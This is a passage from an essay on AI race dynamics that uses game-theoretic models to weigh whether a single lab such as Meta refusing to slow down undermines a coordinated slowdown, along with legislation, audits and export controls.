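Forlini (2026), in *Meta’s Muse models reach the AI frontier*, says Meta may be the "weakest link". If Meta refused to slow down, the other labs would have to speed up again or let it pass them, so there would effectively be no slowdown.

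This is too strong if each lab adds its own share of the danger, as in Gan's model. When one of three labs slows to the common rule's pace, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three. Gan doesn't report what happens when two labs slow down and one refuses. A rough calculation from the paper's figures puts the chance of catastrophe at about 40% if the third lab keeps racing as before, and about 45% if it goes as fast as the model allows. Two labs out of three could therefore achieve much of the benefit, though each would be tempted to speed up again.

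The objection is stronger if the danger depends only on the most capable model, as in both of Fudenberg and Koh's papers. A single lab that keeps racing can then bring back all the risk. But a lab that is behind needs time to reach the point where the leaders stopped. If Meta were three months behind, the leaders could pause for about three months before its refusal to pause made any difference.

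The leaders also need to believe that the laggard will slow down once it catches up. In one example in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a leader that waits for a rival and then finds it still racing earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start. A purely profit-maximising leader that expected this wouldn't wait. But the loss is small enough that a leader with even modest concern for others' safety might take the chance.

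Secrecy makes it riskier for labs to wait for safety research. If safety research moves at half the labs' top speed and the other labs keep to that pace, a lab that secretly works at full speed for six months can build a lead worth three months of full-speed work before anyone notices. Outside evaluators in each lab would shorten the time a lab could hide its progress, which is a good reason to begin with Amodei's first step.

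In late November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called for legislation, including limits on how fast AI can improve itself. Such a law wouldn't need Zuckerberg's consent. Anthropic also began to slow some of its own work. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Michael Parekh's newsletter. The 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require.

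Meta has accepted weaker common rules. On September 29 it signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The accord provides for internal controls and independent audits, but it is voluntary and does not limit the speed of development. Gan calculates that if all three labs spent 25% of their compute on safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. The labs would respond by racing faster, which would cancel part of the benefit.

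An American law would also not apply to Chinese labs such as Moonshot, which has at times been ahead of Meta. Amodei therefore wants talks with China while the United States keeps its export controls. If those controls kept Chinese labs well behind, American companies could slow down for longer before any of those labs caught up.
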